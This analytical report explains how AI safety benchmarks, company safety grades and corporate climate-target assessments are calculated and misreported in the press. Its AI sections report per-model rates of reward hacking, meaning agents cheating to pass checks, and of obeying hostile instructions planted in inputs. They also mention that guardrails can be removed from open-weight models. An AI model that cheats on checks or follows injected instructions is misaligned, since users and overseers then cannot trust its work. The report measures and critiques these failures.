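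Zero successes in 1,500 attacks would put the success rate below about 0.2% if the attacks were independent, but that limit is too optimistic because all of them combined items from one list of known methods. Kaur argues that a failed attack is informative only if it would probably have worked on an unsafe model, and that testers should check this on a model they know to be vulnerable. Grok and Gemini served as that check here, and their results are better evidence than the 0.2% limit. The ranking of Fable and Sol above Grok and Gemini is hard to dispute, but the zeros don't mean that Fable and Sol never gave a harmful answer, because an attack that worked on 70% of the requests in a domain would have counted as a failure.

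The test also shows how much the success rate depends on the attacker. On Grok, 63 of 1,000 randomly assembled attacks succeeded (6%), compared with 385 of 500 expert-guided attacks (77%). On Gemini, the rates were 2% and 46%. Grok's overall rate was 30% because FAR.AI ran twice as many random attacks as expert-guided ones.

### The Artificial Analysis Safety Index

A model that refuses every request gets a perfect score on all of the rates so far. Artificial Analysis tried to fix this with its Safety Index, launched on 1 December 2026. According to the firm's *Toward a safer future* (2026), the index combines five evaluations. Four are the firm's versions of public tests (FORTRESS, CyberSecEval, Iris Safety and OR-Bench), and the fifth is its own test of whether refusals hold up under common attacks. The score averages the share of harmful requests that a model refuses and the share of harmless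 requests that it answers, with more weight on the refusals.

The relative weight given to risk and over-refusal can decide which model ranks first. *FORTRESS* (Knight, Deshpande and colleagues) paired each harmful prompt with a harmless version and reported separate scores for risk and over-refusal, both out of 100, where lower is better. The last two columns below combine these scores as the index does, by subtracting their weighted average from 100.

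| Model | Risk | Over-refusal | Equal weights | Risk counts three times as much |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 14.09 | 21.8 | 82.1 | 84.0 |
| o1 | 21.69 | 5.2 | 86.6 | 82.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.29 | 1.4 | 66.2 | 49.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 78.05 | 0.06 | 60.9 | 41.4 |

OpenAI's o1 leads until risk gets about 69% of the weight, after which Claude 3.5 Sonnet does. The other two models stay behind under both weightings. A model that refused everything would score 75 in the last column, well ahead of Gemini 2.5 Pro, so weighting refusals heavily again partly rewards refusing everything. The table illustrates the effect of the weights but does not predict any model's position on the index, because these are older models and the index uses refusal rates instead of these risk scores. Scale AI's *Fortress* leaderboard avoids choosing weights by ranking models on risk and printing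 the over-refusal score in brackets, which lets a buyer apply different weights.

The index covers less than its name suggests. Artificial Analysis began with harms that almost everyone condemns, including offensive hacking, self-harm, child endangerment, and chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. It left out bias, manipulation and ideological preference because the right answer is a matter of judgement, and data privacy because so much depends on context. Deception, flattery and malicious use of tools are also planned for later versions. Starting with clear cases makes sense, given the trouble with "harmful" requests about dating apps. But a hospital can't use this score to judge whether a model will leak patient records.

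The comparison between proprietary and open-weight models is the hardest to interpret. Artificial Analysis tested proprietary models through their makers' own services, which can include filters that block a request or an answer regardless of what the model itself would have done. It ran open-weight models on its own machines without these filters. It did this to simulate what "a motivated actor" could do with each model. Someone who downloads an open-weight model can leave the filter out, but has to go through the maker's service to use a proprietary one.

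Suppose a proprietary model and an open-weight model have had equally good safety training, and each refuses 80% of harmful requests by itself. If the proprietary model's service has a filter that stops three quarters of the rest, its refusal rate will be 95%, against 80% for the open-weight model. The 15-point gap is real for a government worried about misuse, but it is misleading for a researcher who wants to know which company trained its model better, or for a business that would run the open-weight model behind its own filter.

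The test may understate what a determined attacker could do with open-weight models. Artificial Analysis tested these models with their trained refusals intact. Homeland Security News Wire's *Guardrails Under Test*, which reports on a benchmark of terrorist misuse, concludes that people can probably remove the guardrails from any open-weight model. The index therefore compares what an attacker gets from proprietary models through their makers' services with what an attacker gets from unmodified downloads of open-weight models. Comparing the models themselves would mean testing both kinds without filters, which for proprietary models requires the makers' cooperation.

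### The Frontier Hazard Tracker

The index measures refusals, but an AI agent can also do damage while carrying out a legitimate task. Gray Swan's Frontier Hazard Tracker tests for this. Its measures include reward hacking, in which an agent cheats to pass a check instead of doing the work, and how often an agent obeys, within 15 attempts, hostile instructions planted in its input. Whitehead (2026), in *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, reports large differences between models, with open-weight models generally doing worse.

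Fakti's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reports reward hacking rates of 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra, 4.1% for both Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. On planted instructions, Google's newer Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Carbon had rates of 2.3% and 2.5%, while Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro had 64.7% and Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL had 94.3%. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* reports double-digit reward hacking rates for Moonshot and Nvidia, so these two developers had high rates on both measures.

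The tracker can't confirm or refute the Safety Index, because refusing to help with a weapon and refraining from cheating on a coding task are different behaviours. If the same models did well on both, that would suggest that developers who are careful about one behaviour are also careful about others, though the two projects are not fully independent. Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA and Microsoft Develop New AI Risk Controls for Open Models* (2026) reports that the index incorporates a list of risks drawn up by Nvidia and Microsoft. Gray Swan, a launch partner of the index, introduced 12 of the tracker's 17 tests with Nvidia. Nvidia's models did badly on the tracker, which makes it less likely that the company's involvement tilted the results in its favour.

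Most of the problems described above would not explain large gaps on the tracker, such as 0.8% against 62.8%, but they might explain the gap between Astra's 0.8% and Fable's 4.1%. The reward-hacking test has only 25 scenarios, so if each counts equally, a model that always cheated in one scenario and never in the others would have a rate of 4%. One scenario that happens to elicit cheating from Fable could therefore explain nearly the whole difference. So could a judge that wrongly flagged 3% of Fable's runs without cheating and none of Astra's.

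Gray Swan says developers should aim for a rate very close to zero, because agents get many chances to cheat in a day's work. If real work resembled the test, an agent with 1,000 such chances would cheat about 8 times at Astra's rate and 41 times at Fable's. A company that switched from Fable to Astra and gave it five times as much work would have about as much cheating as before.

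## What do letter grades for AI companies' safety measure?

Refusal rates and attack success rates describe models, but a buyer or regulator may want to judge the company behind them. The *AI Safety Index* (2026) gives companies letter grades for safety. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, publishes the index twice a year. In the July 2026 edition, Anthropic came first of nine companies with a C+, while xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

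### From 37 indicators to one letter

The institute's staff collect evidence on 37 indicators, such as whether a company has a whistleblowing policy or how its model scores on a safety benchmark. They sort the indicators into six domains and send the evidence to seven outside experts in AI and its governance. Each expert gives every company a grade from A+ to F in the domains that match their expertise, and decides how much each indicator counts. The institute then counts an A as 4.0, a B as 3.0, a C as 2.0, a D as 1.0 and an F as zero, adding 0.3 for a plus and subtracting 0.3 for a minus. It averages the experts' grades in each domain, averages the six domain scores, and turns the result back into a letter.

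The findings that no company beat a C+ and that three companies failed both depend on how that last step rounds the scores. The published grades are consistent with always rounding down, so Anthropic's 2.66 became a C+ although it was only 0.04 short of a B-. Rounding to the nearest grade would give Anthropic a B-, OpenAI a C+, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud a D, and xAI and DeepSeek a D-, leaving Mistral as the only company to fail.

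The gap between an F and a D- is 0.7 points, about twice the gap between any other two neighbouring grades. If six experts gave a company a D- in one domain and the seventh gave it an F, the average would be 0.6 and the published grade would be an F. The institute keeps individual grades confidential, so a reader can't distinguish that case from seven Fs.

### Evidence behind the grades

The table sets the domain grades of three companies beside their overall grades.

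| Domain | Indicators | Main evidence | Anthropic | Alibaba Cloud | xAI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Risk Assessment | 6 | Companies' accounts of how they test for dangerous abilities | C+ | F | D- |
| Current Harms | 9 | Four sets of benchmark results, product safeguards, reported incidents, military work | B- | C- | F |
| Safety Frameworks | 4 | Published plans for handling severe risks | B- | D- | D |
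| Existential Safety | 4 | Published strategies, monitoring plans, safety research | D+ | F | F |
| Governance and Accountability | 4 | Legal structure, whistleblowing policies, treatment of critics | B | D- | F |
| Information Sharing | 10 | Documents about models, signatures on voluntary codes, lobbying | B+ | D | D |
| Overall | 37 | | C+ (2.66) | D- (0.87) | F (0.65) |

Only four of the 37 indicators are benchmark results for the companies' models. If the experts weighted every indicator within a domain equally, those four would make up about 7% of the overall grade. Most of the rest concern policies, documents and the company's public record. Survey answers add detail on whistleblowing, outside testing and the company's internal use of models. The experts use their judgement to assign grades based on all of this.

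Risk Assessment grades the quality of a company's testing, although the name might suggest a measure of how risky the models are. A company can earn a good grade in this domain by carefully documenting that its model could be dangerous. OpenAI's evidence in this domain includes its own conclusion that GPT-5.5 has "High" capability in biology and chemistry, which triggers extra safeguards under OpenAI's system.

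Some of the benchmark averages that the experts received look wrong. HELM Safety combines five tests. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.00 on one of them, a multiple-choice test of social bias, but its published average of 0.87 matches the average of the other four. With all five, the average would be 0.70, close to Mistral's 0.67. Random guessing would score above zero, so the 0.00 probably comes from a formatting fault. Leaving it out may be fair, but the table has no note about the omission. On HELM AIR, which tests refusals of requests that break regulations or company policies, Google's average of 0.77 is lower than all four of its category scores (0.81 to 0.85), so no weighting of those scores could produce it.

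The evidence for a company's grades sometimes covers more than one model. The experts judged xAI's risk assessment from documents on Grok 4.1, but its benchmark results were for Grok 4.3. Meta had no results on any of the four benchmarks, so its D- in Current Harms comes entirely from other evidence.

### What the average hides

Anthropic's overall grade of C+ combines grades ranging from B+ for sharing information to D+ for its plans to control AI that could match or exceed human abilities. A hospital choosing a supplier and a government worried about losing control of AI would care about different individual grades, and neither could work those out from the C+.

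Companies whose models do well on safety tests can still get low grades. Alibaba's model had the highest HELM Safety average of the eight tested, 0.98, compared with 0.97 for OpenAI's and 0.96 for Anthropic's. On HELM AIR, Z.ai's model came first with 0.94. Yet Z.ai and Alibaba finished fifth and sixth overall, both with a D-, largely because they have published little about their safety plans. The grades could still be right, since a company can train a model to refuse harmful requests and still be unprepared for a serious accident. But the overall grade is a poor guide to which models refuse harmful requests.

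Two companies can also get an F for very different reasons. In Current Harms, the experts failed xAI over reports that its Grok model had produced sexualised images of real people, including children. In Risk Assessment, they failed DeepSeek, whose entries in the evidence sheet on dangerous-capability tests mostly read "Not Mentioned". Both grades count as an F in the average, although the first reflects reported harm and the second missing documents.

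The grading instructions make it hard to separate a missing assessment from uncontrolled harm. They describe an F in Risk Assessment as "No credible assessment; serious harm uncontrolled". DeepSeek's missing documents support the first half, but they don't show whether serious harm is uncontrolled. An expert who believed only the first half would have no grade that fits.

### What silence costs

The institute acknowledges that it is hard to tell poor transparency from poor safety work, and that it cannot verify what companies say about themselves. A company can therefore get a low grade because it keeps good work private, or a high grade based on claims that nobody has checked. When it released the previous edition, the Future of Life Institute (2025) attributed the gap between the leaders and the rest partly to "limited disclosure", and also to weak evidence of systematic safety processes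 and uneven use of robust tests.

Failing to answer the survey can lower a company's score in two ways. First, answering is one of the ten Information Sharing indicators. If those ten counted equally, going from an F to an A on this one would raise the overall score by 4/60, or about 0.07. Second, a company that doesn't answer withholds evidence that could have raised its score on other indicators. In a review of whistleblowing policies, the institute rated 29 items from 0 to 10 and gave zero wherever it found no information. Z.ai answered the survey but skipped the whistleblowing part, and averaged 0.0. Google also skipped that part, reporting no changes since the previous year, but averaged 5.6, presumably because it had described its policy before.

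The institute counted a missing policy as the worst possible policy but ignored a missing benchmark result. The Center for AI Safety's collection has six tests, on which lower scores are better. Alibaba had no result on the test that measures how often attackers can make an AI agent misbehave, so its average of 56.3 covers only the other five. If it had done as badly as DeepSeek on that test, its average would have been about 62.

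The five companies that answered the 2026 survey took the first five places, and the four that didn't took the last four. Companies with more safety work to report may also be more willing to answer, so this doesn't show that answering raised their scores. But fifth-placed Z.ai led sixth-placed Alibaba by only 0.01 (0.88 to 0.87), even though Alibaba's published grade is at least as good in every domain. Z.ai answered the survey, and its chief executive signed the institute's October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until it is safe. Both are among the ten indicators, and either could easily account for Z.ai's lead.

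xAI was 0.05 short of a D-, so under equal weights full credit for answering the survey could have lifted it out of the failing group. Mistral's position is less sensitive to its silence. It needed another 0.37 to reach a D-, and its model had the worst average on all four benchmarks.

### Does the index suit open models?

Mistral objects that the framework does not suit developers of open models, whose weights anyone can download and modify. One indicator does count against them because it measures whether a company prevents users from removing a model's safeguards through further training, which is very hard once the weights are public. But other indicators give credit for openness, because users can run an open model without sending their data to the developer, and outside researchers can study it in depth.

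Most of Mistral's low grades have little to do with open weights. A company that releases its model's weights can still publish a safety framework, answer a survey or train the model to refuse more harmful requests. Z.ai also releases the weights of its leading model, and Z.ai scored 0.88 to Mistral's 0.33. Open weights may explain part of Mistral's score, but they can't explain why Mistral came last.

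### Did OpenAI get worse?

The scorecard shows OpenAI falling from a C+ in the winter 2025 edition to a C in July 2026. Under the rounding rule, a C+ requires at least 2.30, and OpenAI's new score is 2.28, so its score may have fallen by as little as 0.02. If all seven experts graded a domain and one of them lowered OpenAI's grade there by a full letter, its overall score would drop by 1/(7 × 6), or about 0.024. The report's results chapter, however, gives OpenAI a C+ for the same 2.28.

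The method changed between the two editions. The institute kept 35 indicators and added two to Current Harms, one on major safety incidents and one on military work. It also added Robert Trager to the expert panel and revised the survey questions about how independent a company's outside testers are.

OpenAI's conduct changed too. In February 2026, for example, it agreed to supply AI for the Pentagon's classified networks. But some of what counted against it predated the winter edition, including an April 2025 version of its safety framework that the experts criticised. The new indicators can also bring in old events, such as OpenAI's removal of its general ban on military uses in January 2024, although the experts single out only Anthropic in their published comments on military work.

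Nobody outside the Future of Life Institute can separate these causes. The experts grade whole domains, so a reader can't subtract the two new indicators, and individual grades are confidential, so a reader can't leave out the new expert. The letter change is therefore very weak evidence that OpenAI became less careful. If the comparison starts from the summer 2025 edition instead, when OpenAI scored 2.10, its score rose by 0.18 over the year and its letter stayed at C. That edition had only 33 indicators, so the rise is not clear evidence of better conduct either.

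xAI's fall from a D to an F is harder to dismiss. It lost at least 0.35 points overall, which would take a drop of more than two full letters if it all came from one domain. Even here, though, conduct and measurement changed together. The reports about Grok's images appeared in early 2026, just as the institute added an indicator for incidents, and xAI failed to answer the survey for the first time.

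### Narrower ratings

Other organisations rate AI companies on fewer subjects. SaferAI, a risk management nonprofit, ranks companies only on their published safety frameworks. The Future of Life Institute used SaferAI's indicators and evidence for its own Safety Frameworks domain but had its own experts do the grading. If the two ratings of frameworks agreed, that would therefore support them less than if each group had gathered its own evidence.

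Companies can rank differently in one domain than they do overall, even when the same judges grade the same evidence. In the Safety Frameworks domain, xAI's D puts it fifth, ahead of Z.ai and Alibaba, but in the overall safety index it came seventh, behind both. xAI has published a framework and the other two haven't. Both rankings can be right, although a buyer comparing them might suspect that one was mistaken.

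Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index, first published in 2023, rates how much developers disclose about their models. A company can be open without being careful, as one item in the safety index shows. Of the nine companies, only Anthropic and xAI publish any of their system prompts, the standing instructions that guide deployed models. A ranking on that item alone would put xAI above OpenAI and Google DeepMind. xAI's disclosure is useful to outside researchers, but it doesn't offset the reports about Grok's images.

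Policies and conduct can differ in the same way within one company. Meta averaged 4.7 out of 10 in the review of whistleblowing policies, not far behind Anthropic's 5.7. But the experts marked Meta down for enforcing an agreement that bars a former employee from criticising the company, conduct that a rating based only on written policies would not reflect.

### How headlines shortened the grades

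The headline of *It's 'kind of jarring'* (Kulp, 2025), a Fortune article about the winter edition, describes Meta, DeepSeek and xAI as earning "some of the worst grades possible on an existential safety index". Existential Safety is one of six domains. All three companies had an overall D in that edition, which is poor but not among the worst grades possible. A reader who saw only the headline could easily think the grades it describes cover everything the companies do, rather than their plans for future AI.

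eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) opens with overall scores of 2.66 for Anthropic, 2.28 for OpenAI and 2.01 for Google DeepMind, and connects them to questions about suppliers' governance and safety controls. Those questions are close to what the index covers, but two decimal places suggest more precision than a few experts' letter grades can support. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) opens with a specific finding, that companies had weakened key safety commitments, before turning to grades and rankings. Unlike an overall grade, that finding can be checked by comparing old and new versions of the companies' published frameworks.

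The institute's publicity also encourages readers to treat the grades as a ranking of safety. In July 2025 it announced the summer edition with the headline *Google DeepMind Falls Behind OpenAI in Latest Safety Review*, and a year later the key findings of its report described Mistral as "dead last on safety". The warning that poor transparency and poor safety work are hard to tell apart comes much later in the report, in the section on limitations.

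## What happened when outside assessors added up climate targets?

Since 2022, researchers at NewClimate Institute, a German nonprofit, have tried to work out what the climate promises of some of the world's largest companies amount to. Companies usually state their targets as percentages, and each company chooses what its percentage refers to. This makes the targets hard to add up, even though emissions, unlike AI scores, have a common unit, the tonne of carbon dioxide equivalent.

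### From percentages to tonnes

Companies sort their emissions into three scopes. Scope 1 is what a company emits directly, scope 2 comes from producing the energy it buys, and scope 3 comes from its suppliers and from customers who use its products. A pledge of "net zero operations" normally covers only scopes 1 and 2, so if scope 3 makes up 90% of a company's footprint, the pledge applies to 10% of it.

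Some real targets shrink even more when measured against the company's full footprint. Day, Hans and colleagues (2024) calculated in *Corporate Climate Responsibility Monitor 2024* that Volkswagen's promise to cut its scope 1 and 2 emissions by 50.4% by 2030 amounts to a 3% cut overall, and that Walmart's promise of a 65% cut amounts to 5%.

Targets also come in two forms. An absolute target limits total emissions, while an intensity target limits emissions per unit of output, such as grams per kilometre driven. Total emissions are output multiplied by intensity, so if a company cuts its intensity by 30% while its output grows by 50%, its emissions rise by 5% (1.5 × 0.7 = 1.05).

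To convert an intensity target into tonnes, an assessor has to guess how much the company will grow. Volkswagen aims to cut emissions per kilometre from its new cars and vans by 30%. If activity stays constant, total emissions from their use also fall by 30%. But Volkswagen told CDP, a nonprofit that collects environmental data from companies, to expect a fall of about 6%. That would be consistent with the target if activity grew by about a third (0.94/0.70 = 1.34), though the assumptions behind Volkswagen's estimate are not public. All of the group's targets together amount to a cut of 23% using the 30% figure, or 13% using the 6% figure. The corresponding totals for Toyota are 26% and 17%.

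Differences in base year are easier to correct, provided the company publishes its past emissions. If a company emitted 120 tonnes in 2015 and 100 tonnes in 2019, "50% below 2015" means 60 tonnes, which is only 40% below 2019. A target is easier to meet if emissions were unusually high in the base year. For this reason, the pharmacy chain CVS Health might be able to meet its 2030 target with little extra effort, according to NewClimate Institute's *Major companies largely fail net zero climate pledge test* (2022).

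Offsets can let a company meet a climate target without cutting its own emissions. A company that buys an offset pays someone else to reduce emissions or remove carbon dioxide from the air, and subtracts the result from its own total. In the 2024 edition, Day and colleagues examined a proposal to let companies buy credits for up to half of each year's scope 3 emissions. Under this rule, a company that had promised to cut those emissions by 40% could let them rise by 20%. If they started at 100 units and rose to 120, credits for half would bring the total down to 60, which meets the target. Of 14 companies with suitable data, eight could have increased their scope 3 emissions by 2030 and three could have kept them level.

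### Two figures for the same electricity

Companies can calculate their emissions from electricity in two ways. The location-based method multiplies the electricity a company uses by the average emissions of the local grid. The market-based method also accounts for renewable energy certificates and contracts with renewable generators, even if those generators supply a different grid.

A data centre that uses 1 billion kilowatt-hours a year from a grid that emits 400 grams per kilowatt-hour has location-based emissions of 400,000 tonnes. If it buys certificates for 90% of its electricity, its market-based emissions are 40,000 tonnes. If it then doubles its consumption and buys certificates for all of it, the location-based figure rises to 800,000 tonnes and the market-based figure falls to zero.

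Large technology companies show a similar pattern. Carbon Market Watch's *Race Against the Climate Clock* reports that their location-based emissions have surged since 2019, while many use the market-based method to claim that their emissions from electricity are falling. Carbon Market Watch is a nonprofit that works with NewClimate Institute on the monitor.

The market-based figure is more misleading if buying a certificate doesn't cause anyone to generate more renewable power. Earlier research cited in *Renewable energy certificates threaten the integrity of corporate science-based targets* (Bjørn, Lloyd and colleagues, 2022) suggests that it usually doesn't. Without the reductions that the 115 companies in the study had claimed through certificates, their combined scope 2 emissions from 2015 to 2019 no longer fell fast enough to match the goal of limiting warming to 1.5°C. If the trend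 continued, 42% of the scope 2 cuts that the companies had promised would not actually happen.

The market-based total can count a certificate from an old dam the same way as a contract that finances a new wind farm, although the contract is a better reason to report lower emissions. PepsiCo, for example, claimed that 70% of its electricity in 2021 was renewable. Day, Mooldijk and colleagues (2023) found in *Corporate Climate Responsibility Monitor 2023* that less than 20% came from PepsiCo's own generation or direct purchase agreements with generators, and that certificates accounted for most of the rest.

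### One set of pledges, two results

NewClimate Institute's *Corporate Climate Responsibility Monitor 2022* (2022), the first edition of the monitor, assessed 25 companies that had all promised some form of net-zero emissions or carbon neutrality. Together they emitted about 2.7 billion tonnes in 2019. The researchers gave two figures for the cuts the companies had committed to by their various target years: 40% on average, and less than 20%.

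The 40% is the average for the 13 companies that had explained what their pledges meant. The other 12 had not committed to any specific reduction for their target year. The lower figure covers all 25 companies and counts those 12 as zero. If all the companies were the same size, this alone would bring the figure down to 13/25 × 40% = 20.8%. Differences in company size can account for the rest of the difference.

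The 12 companies might cut their emissions by anything from nothing to 100%, so neither figure is a forecast. If all the companies were the same size, the combined cut could be anywhere from 21% to 69%. NewClimate Institute also described the planned cut in combined emissions as "40% at most", but the pledges could deliver more than that.

NewClimate Institute's press release made the figures easy to confuse by applying the 40% average to all 25 companies in its first sentence and to the 13 in a later paragraph. Goodkind's *There's a disappointing gap between companies' promises about climate change* (2022), in Fortune, reported the 40% without mentioning the 13. Insurance Journal's *Corporate Climate Targets to Have Limited Impact on Greenhouse Gas Emissions* (2022) used "less than a fifth" instead. A reader of both articles could easily have thought one of them had the number wrong.

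### Why the editions do not form a series

The table shows why the results of the monitor's four editions can't be compared to see whether companies are becoming more ambitious.

| Edition | Companies behind the figure | Target year | Type of figure | Promised cut |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2022 | 13 of 25 | Each company's net-zero year | Average | 40% |
| 2022 | All 25 | Each company's net-zero year | Share of combined emissions | Under 20% |
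| 2022 | Not specified | 2030 | Average | 23% |
| 2023 | All 24 | Each company's net-zero year | Share of combined emissions | 36% |
| 2023 | 22 of 24 | 2030 | Median | 15% to 21% |
| 2024 | 47 of 51 | 2030 | Median | 30% to 33% |
| 2025 | 39 of 55 had clear targets | 2030 | None published | None |

The 2023 figure of 36% looks like a decline from 40% or a large improvement on "under 20%", depending on which earlier figure it is compared with. Only the second comparison uses the same type of figure, but just ten of the 24 companies had been in the first edition. The researchers also changed how they counted vague pledges. In 2023, for the 11 companies that had not said how much they would cut by their net-zero year, they used each company's nearest earlier target as a minimum. Foxconn, for example, had promised a 63% cut by 2035, so they assumed at least the same cut by 2050. The 2022 total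 counted only specific commitments for the net-zero year, so a pledge like this would have added nothing.

The 36% represents about 790 million of the companies' 2.2 billion tonnes. Another 890 million tonnes fell under targets too ambiguous to interpret, the targets did not cover 420 million, and companies planned to offset about 100 million. Day and colleagues saw only limited signs of improvement among the ten companies in both editions.

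The medians for 2030 look more comparable. In both editions, the lower end of the range counts only absolute targets, and the upper end assumes that intensity targets will produce equally large absolute cuts. The median rose from 15–21% in 2023 to 30–33% in 2024, but the number of companies used to calculate it more than doubled. Iberdrola, GSK and Enel, which promised some of the largest cuts in 2024, were not in the 2023 sample.

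Some of the increase was real, since 19 of the 51 companies had updated their 2030 targets in the previous two years. Finding out how much would require calculating the median for the same companies in both years. Day and colleagues called the change "modest progress", which is fairer than calling it a doubling.

A median also doesn't show how much the companies' combined emissions would fall. If three companies emit 1, 1 and 98 million tonnes and promise cuts of 50%, 30% and 5%, the median promise is 30%, but their combined emissions would fall by only 5.7%. Trellis correctly reported the 2024 figure as a median. Grist reported that the companies' plans would "collectively" reduce emissions by about 30%, which doesn't follow from the median. NewClimate Institute again contributed to the confusion by describing the same figure as an average in its press release, *Slow improvement in companies’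 climate targets threatened by potential new offsetting loophole* (2024).

CFO Dive misread the 2023 figure of 36% in a different way. It reported that the companies would cut their emissions by this much by 2050 "based on their current practices". But the 36% came from the companies' promises, some with target dates as early as 2030. A forecast based on current practices would need evidence of what the companies are doing.

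### Why the 2025 edition had no median

*Corporate Climate Responsibility Monitor 2025* (Hans, Smit et al., 2025) did not publish a median. Carbon Market Watch explained that the 2030 targets were "no longer convertible into concrete aggregate emission reductions".

For 16 of the 55 companies, the researchers could not determine what the 2030 target meant for the full footprint, compared with four of 51 a year earlier. The 2024 edition had given a figure for nine of the 16, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Toyota and Volkswagen. The number of undetermined targets rose because the researchers had become less willing to fill gaps with assumptions when only five years remained. Hans and colleagues found no sign that companies were backtracking more widely on their targets.

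The gaps differed by industry. Technology companies relied heavily on market-based accounting while their electricity demand grew. Carmakers had intensity targets. The food companies Danone and JBS might count carbon that soil and plants absorb. The clothing company lululemon had a target for emissions per unit of profit, which it could partly meet by becoming more profitable.

Hans and colleagues were right not to publish a median for the 39 companies with clear targets. Companies that explain their targets may well differ from those that don't, and readers would probably have applied the result to all 55, as they did with the 40% figure in 2022. The decision also suggests that readers should be careful with the 2024 median, because its narrow range of 30% to 33% did not show a ten-point uncertainty about Volkswagen alone.

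Even a company's footprint, the denominator of all these percentages, can be incomplete. Volkswagen first disclosed the scope 3 emissions of Traton, its truck and bus subsidiary, in its report for 2024. They came to more than 343 million tonnes, roughly 43% of the group's emissions, but Volkswagen had still not added them to its published total.

### The Science Based Targets initiative's reply

The Science Based Targets initiative (SBTi), which checks companies' climate targets against its own standards, had approved many of the targets that the monitor criticised. It had certified the 2030 targets of 16 of the 24 companies in the 2023 edition as compatible with limiting warming to 1.5°C, "well below 2°C" or 2°C. Day and colleagues judged most of these companies' targets poor. SBTi (2023) published a detailed reply on the day that edition came out.

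SBTi pointed out that some of the targets were old. When it began in 2015, the best available scientific pathways aimed at 2°C, and it has accepted only 1.5°C targets since July 2022. It has companies review their targets every five years, to give those that acted early some stability. The monitor judged all targets against the 1.5°C goal, and a target can meet the rules of 2017 but still be too weak for the climate goals of 2023. Investors need SBTi's judgement to know whether a company followed the rules, and the monitor's to know whether its plans are sufficient. A certificate misleads people mainly when a company advertises it without the date.

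The two organisations also treated scope 3 differently. SBTi requires near-term targets to cover at least 67% of scope 3 emissions, and it does not give scope 3 targets a temperature rating. The monitor considers the full footprint. Suppose scope 3 makes up 90% of a company's emissions, and the company promises to halve scopes 1 and 2 and to cut the covered 67% of scope 3 by a quarter. The total cut is

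0.5 × 10% + 0.25 × 0.67 × 90% = 20%

SBTi might rate the first part of this plan as compatible with 1.5°C, while the monitor would compare the 20% with the 43% by which global emissions need to fall between 2019 and 2030. Each assessment could be correct by its own standard.

But SBTi's website made a misreading likely. On a Q&A page about the 2023 edition, NewClimate Institute objected that the site listed scope 3 targets next to a temperature rating that usually didn't apply to them. Volkswagen's 1.5°C rating covered only 2% of the group's emissions. Even SBTi has trouble keeping the rules straight. Its reply gives the share of scope 3 emissions that a net-zero target must cover as 90% in one passage and 95% in another.

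SBTi said the monitor was factually wrong to state that SBTi's standards include a role for offsetting. SBTi does not let companies count reductions outside their own supply chains towards its targets. However, its rules for farming and forestry use net emissions, so a food company can subtract the carbon that trees and soil on its suppliers' land absorb, but only from its land-related emissions, not its factory emissions.

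The monitor calls this offsetting under another name. SBTi has a good case that the word is misleading, since most readers would think an offset is a credit bought from elsewhere. But both agree on what the rules allow, and the monitor's main concern, whatever the practice is called, is that forests can burn and release their carbon back into the air.

SBTi also said that it reviews far more information than companies publish, some of it commercially sensitive. The monitor uses only public documents. SBTi may therefore know that a company has a solid plan behind a vague target, but outsiders can't check. NewClimate Institute said that it could not objectively determine why the ratings differed, because SBTi does not publish enough detail about its decisions. It also argued that nobody can hold a company to a plan it has not made public. This is a good reason to give a company no credit for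 accountability when its plan is secret, but it doesn't justify assuming that the company has no plan.

Other assessors disagree too. In 2025, Nestlé's targets had a 1.5°C certification from SBTi, ratings of 1.9°C from the financial data company MSCI and more than 2°C from the think tank Planet Tracker, and a "poor" rating from the monitor for 2030.

### How Nestlé's 50% became 18%

Nestlé has promised to halve its emissions by 2030. In 2022 the monitor's researchers concluded that this "may really mean only an 18% reduction", as Askew (2022) reported in *'We’re fooled into believing that these companies are taking sufficient action'*. They concluded this partly because they suspected Nestlé was measuring its cut against the emissions it would have in 2030 if it did nothing, rather than against its emissions in a past year.

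Nestlé replied that the *Corporate Climate Responsibility Monitor* contained "significant inaccuracies". The company said it aimed to cut emissions by 46 million tonnes from its 2018 baseline of 92 million tonnes, even as it grew, and that the target covered all three scopes and did not rely on offsets.

In the 2023 edition, the researchers took account of Nestlé's clarification about the target's baseline, having apparently misread the baseline before. But their estimate hardly changed, at 16% to 21% of Nestlé's 2019 emissions.

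A rough calculation shows how both sides can be describing the same plan. The target covers about 80% of Nestlé's 2018 emissions, so the full footprint was about 115 million tonnes, and a cut of 46 million is 40% of that. A target can include parts of all three scopes and still leave out a fifth of the total. According to Day and colleagues, Nestlé also planned to count 12.3 million tonnes of carbon removal and 13 million tonnes from other projects in its supply chain. Without these, the cut is

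(46 − 12.3 − 13) / 115 = 18%

Coverage therefore accounts for 10 of the 32 percentage points between Nestlé's figure and the monitor's, and the removals and supply-chain projects account for the other 22. Whether to count those measures depends on the standard used, but the 50% applies to only part of the footprint under any standard. A reader who saw only the headline target would not know that.

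The argument resumed in 2025, when the monitor warned that Nestlé could rely on carbon removals by soil and trees for up to 80% of its 2030 target. Nestlé replied that removals had made up only 9% of its decline in emissions in 2024, as quoted in AgFunderNews' *Danone and Nestlé hit back after new report accuses Big Food*. Both figures can be true, because the 80% is what Nestlé might rely on by 2030 and the 9% is what it reported for a single year. Danone replied that its targets do not include carbon removals by soil. This would refute part of the criticism but leaves open whether Danone might count removals by trees.

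Other companies mostly did not dispute the monitor's arithmetic in their replies. Unilever mentioned its SBTi approval and its A grade from CDP. *New report says companies' climate targets are misleading to the public* (Jordans, 2023) reports that Carrefour also pointed to validation by independent experts. The monitor had objected that Carrefour's 2040 target left out 80% of its stores. Volkswagen cited planned investments of €52 billion in electric vehicles.

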